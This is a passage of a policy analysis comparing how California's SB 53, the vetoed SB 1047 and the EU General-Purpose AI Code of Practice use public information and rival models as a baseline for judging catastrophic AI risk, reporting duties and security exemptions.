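| An article by a person who used no AI | Yes |
| An AI summary above the search results | No, because a model writes it |
| A chatbot's answer that a user pasted into a forum | Yes if the source is the web page, no if it is whatever wrote the text |
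| An article by a person who learned the facts from a chatbot | Probably yes |

The third row is the difficult one. Suppose a model can supply ten pieces of information that an attacker needs, and eight are already on ordinary websites. The risk counts because of the other two. If a user then posts the model's answers about those two on a forum, and the forum page is a separate source, all ten pieces are now public and the exception could apply to all of them.

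This result makes some sense. Attackers can now read the forum without using the model, so withholding the model would prevent less harm than before. But the page exists only because the model wrote its contents, so under the law the developer benefits from a baseline that its own product raised.

Uplift trials have a similar problem when their control groups read AI-written pages. Identifying who or what wrote each page would solve the problem in principle, but this is often impossible. A fixed date would be more practical for a law, because a regulator would only need to know whether a page existed then, and web archives can often show that. But a fixed date would also exclude everything people have since published without AI.

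SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The required reviews don't include the law's exception for public information.

### What the baseline changes under SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. It doesn't ban dangerous releases, so the baseline affects what a company has to disclose but not whether it may release the model.

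The exception also affects which disasters a company has to report. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about harm from a catastrophic risk. Suppose 60 people die in an attack based on a model's instructions, and similar instructions were on a public website. The risk would not legally count as "catastrophic", so the developer might not have to report the attack on that ground. That would be strange, because the authorities would want to know that the attacker had used a model.

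Under SB 53, companies still set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A framework like Microsoft's, which counts the open-weight models already available, could lead a developer to conclude that a new model adds little risk, although the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't let developers discount a risk because other general-purpose models pose it too. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith, so the developer would have to be careful how it described its conclusion. It could be right that its model adds little to what rivals offer but wrong to say that the model poses no catastrophic risk.

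SB 53 also doesn't prevent a company from using a competitor clause that is already in its framework. But if the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

### How the vetoed SB 1047 drew the line

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Whether a release was legal could therefore have depended on the bill's baseline.

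The baseline in California's SB 1047 changed as the bill went through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the March version, in which the test was whether a harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Covered models were those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and those likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks.

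Because the test refers to "a" covered model, the baseline is having no covered model at all. Suppose models A and B are both covered, and either is enough for an attack. The attack would be easy without A, because an attacker could use B, but hard without any covered model, so both models meet the test. Neither would have met the test in Meta's framework, which was whether a threat depended on "this particular model".

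The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced the test based on difficulty with one based on information. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or a version derived from one. It also narrowed the definition of a covered model by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

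| Text | When a danger doesn't count | AI models in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | The harm isn't significantly harder to cause without any covered model | Those too weak to be covered |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | An ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere | Those too small or cheap to be covered, unless derived from a covered model |
| SB 53, 2025 | The information is public elsewhere in a substantially similar form | Only specialised ones |

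These tests can lead to different results even when no rival model is involved. Suppose a task takes a beginner ten months with public information and one month with a new model that only organises the same information better. The model probably counts under the March version, because the task is significantly harder without it. It probably doesn't count under the August version, because an ordinary person could reasonably find the information. The result under SB 53 depends on what "form" means.

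The August version handles the obscure web page better than SB 53 does, because an ordinary person might not reasonably be able to find the page. But it allows smaller AI models into the baseline. If a company had spent $30 million training an open-weight model and published it, a much larger developer could have excused dangerous information from its own model by showing that the smaller model also provided it.

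### What the EU code leaves to developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

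The EU AI Act uses a comparison between models to help determine which companies it covers. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting explain that systemic risk is mainly about capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They expected only about 5 to 15 companies to be affected. On its own, this test would stop covering a model once rivals overtook it, even if the model remained just as dangerous. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and this threshold doesn't change automatically.

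Once the code applies to a model, the developer has to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The code doesn't specify a baseline for this decision. Developers set their own risk levels, normally based on what a model can do, and have to justify them. They also have to leave a safety margin for testing errors and safeguards that fail.

Developers may save some work by comparing a model with one already judged safe. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, they don't have to give outside evaluators free access to it to monitor that risk after release. If this holds for every risk they have identified, they can also skip the six-monthly updates to their report on the model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that they may be able to skip independent testing before release.

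This comparison resembles GAMAB, the European transport rule described earlier, because it doesn't allow each new model to add a little more risk than the last. Developers also can't use a rival's reckless release as the reference model, because they have to show that the reference model complied with the code. In practice, they will mostly use their own earlier models, because they rarely know enough about anyone else's.

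The comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, so it could miss small differences. It also covers only one model at a time, so it leaves out the combined risk from several equally safe models.

### Why security has an exemption and safety doesn't

The code separates safety measures, such as refusals and monitoring, from security measures, which protect a model from theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

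The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a worse model than the one available for free. Only an "inferior" model is exempt, so one that exactly matches the best open-weight model still needs protection. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework was looser. It allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities weren't "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security, which could include an equal model or a slightly better one.

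The exemption doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. Suppose a closed model scores 70 in virology and 60 in maths, while the best open-weight model scores 60 and 80. The closed model is worse on average but better at the more dangerous subject. A cautious developer would compare the models separately for each type of risk.

The exemption also uses a rolling baseline. If open-weight models keep catching up as quickly as they have recently, a company might have to protect its best model carefully in January and be exempt by December. A single developer can end the security commitment for every weaker model by publishing a very capable one.

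Williams and colleagues conclude that the code appears to allow comparisons with open models for security, but that it is less clear whether developers can use competitors' models as a baseline for safety. Markus Anderljung, a coauthor, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the code, so the uncertainty isn't due to unfamiliarity with the text.

The wording supports both readings. The drafters wrote an exemption for security but none for safety, which suggests they didn't want a rival's weak safeguards to excuse a developer's own weak ones. The code also requires developers to estimate the risk from their model, but doesn't instruct them to subtract the risk from other models.

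However, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They have to take the information they gather into account when they apply these criteria, and the code suggests market analyses of other models' capabilities as one source. A developer could argue that its model's risk is acceptable because the same help is already available, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

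Treating the two differently makes practical sense because anyone skilled enough to steal a model from a major laboratory can certainly download a better one, so nearly every thief would switch to the downloadable model. But refusals stop many people who have never run an open-weight model, and attackers who don't switch can account for most of the added risk, as in the earlier example.

The code requires developers to describe foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For a developer that relied on a closed rival's model, one such condition could be the rival tightening its safeguards, because attackers might then be unable to get the same help elsewhere. If that happened, the developer would have to reassess its own model and update its report to the AI Office.

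### One dangerous model under each text

Suppose a large company wants to release a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. An open-weight model gives the same help and performs equally well in general. No website gives that help. The company spent $200 million and used 2 × 10²⁶ calculations to train its model. The developer of the open-weight model used better methods and needed only $30 million and 4 × 10²⁵ calculations.

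| Text | Does the risk count? | What if someone posts the help on a website? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, provided the model "materially contributes" to the harm | Probably not |
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Yes, because the open-weight model performs well enough to be covered too | Only if the harm is still much harder without a covered model |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Unclear: the open-weight model is too small to be covered, but an ordinary person may not be able to use it | No, if an ordinary person could reasonably find it |
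| EU code, safety | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU code, security | Yes, because an equal model isn't exempt | Yes |

The company's model adds almost no risk compared with the open-weight model. Under SB 53, the company still has to treat the help its model gives as a possible catastrophic risk and summarise its assessment. It can add that an equal model is already public, which would give readers both the absolute and the marginal risk.

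A company might argue that its model doesn't "materially contribute" to an attack that would have happened anyway. SB 53 doesn't define those words, and a court that required a but-for test might accept the argument. But the law's exception for public information would then make little sense. It covers only information available from sources "other than a foundation model", and that limit would have almost no effect if a company could point to a rival's model to excuse the same help under a different part of the definition.

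How the August version of SB 1047 applies depends on who counts as an ordinary person. Most people can't run a large model on their own computers, but anyone can use some open-weight models through websites. If a company's competitor had spent $150 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train its model, the bill would have covered that model and the risk would clearly have counted, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

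These answers apply only to the texts in the table. New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the misuse guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, are each worded differently, so a company can't assume that the answer for California also applies to them.
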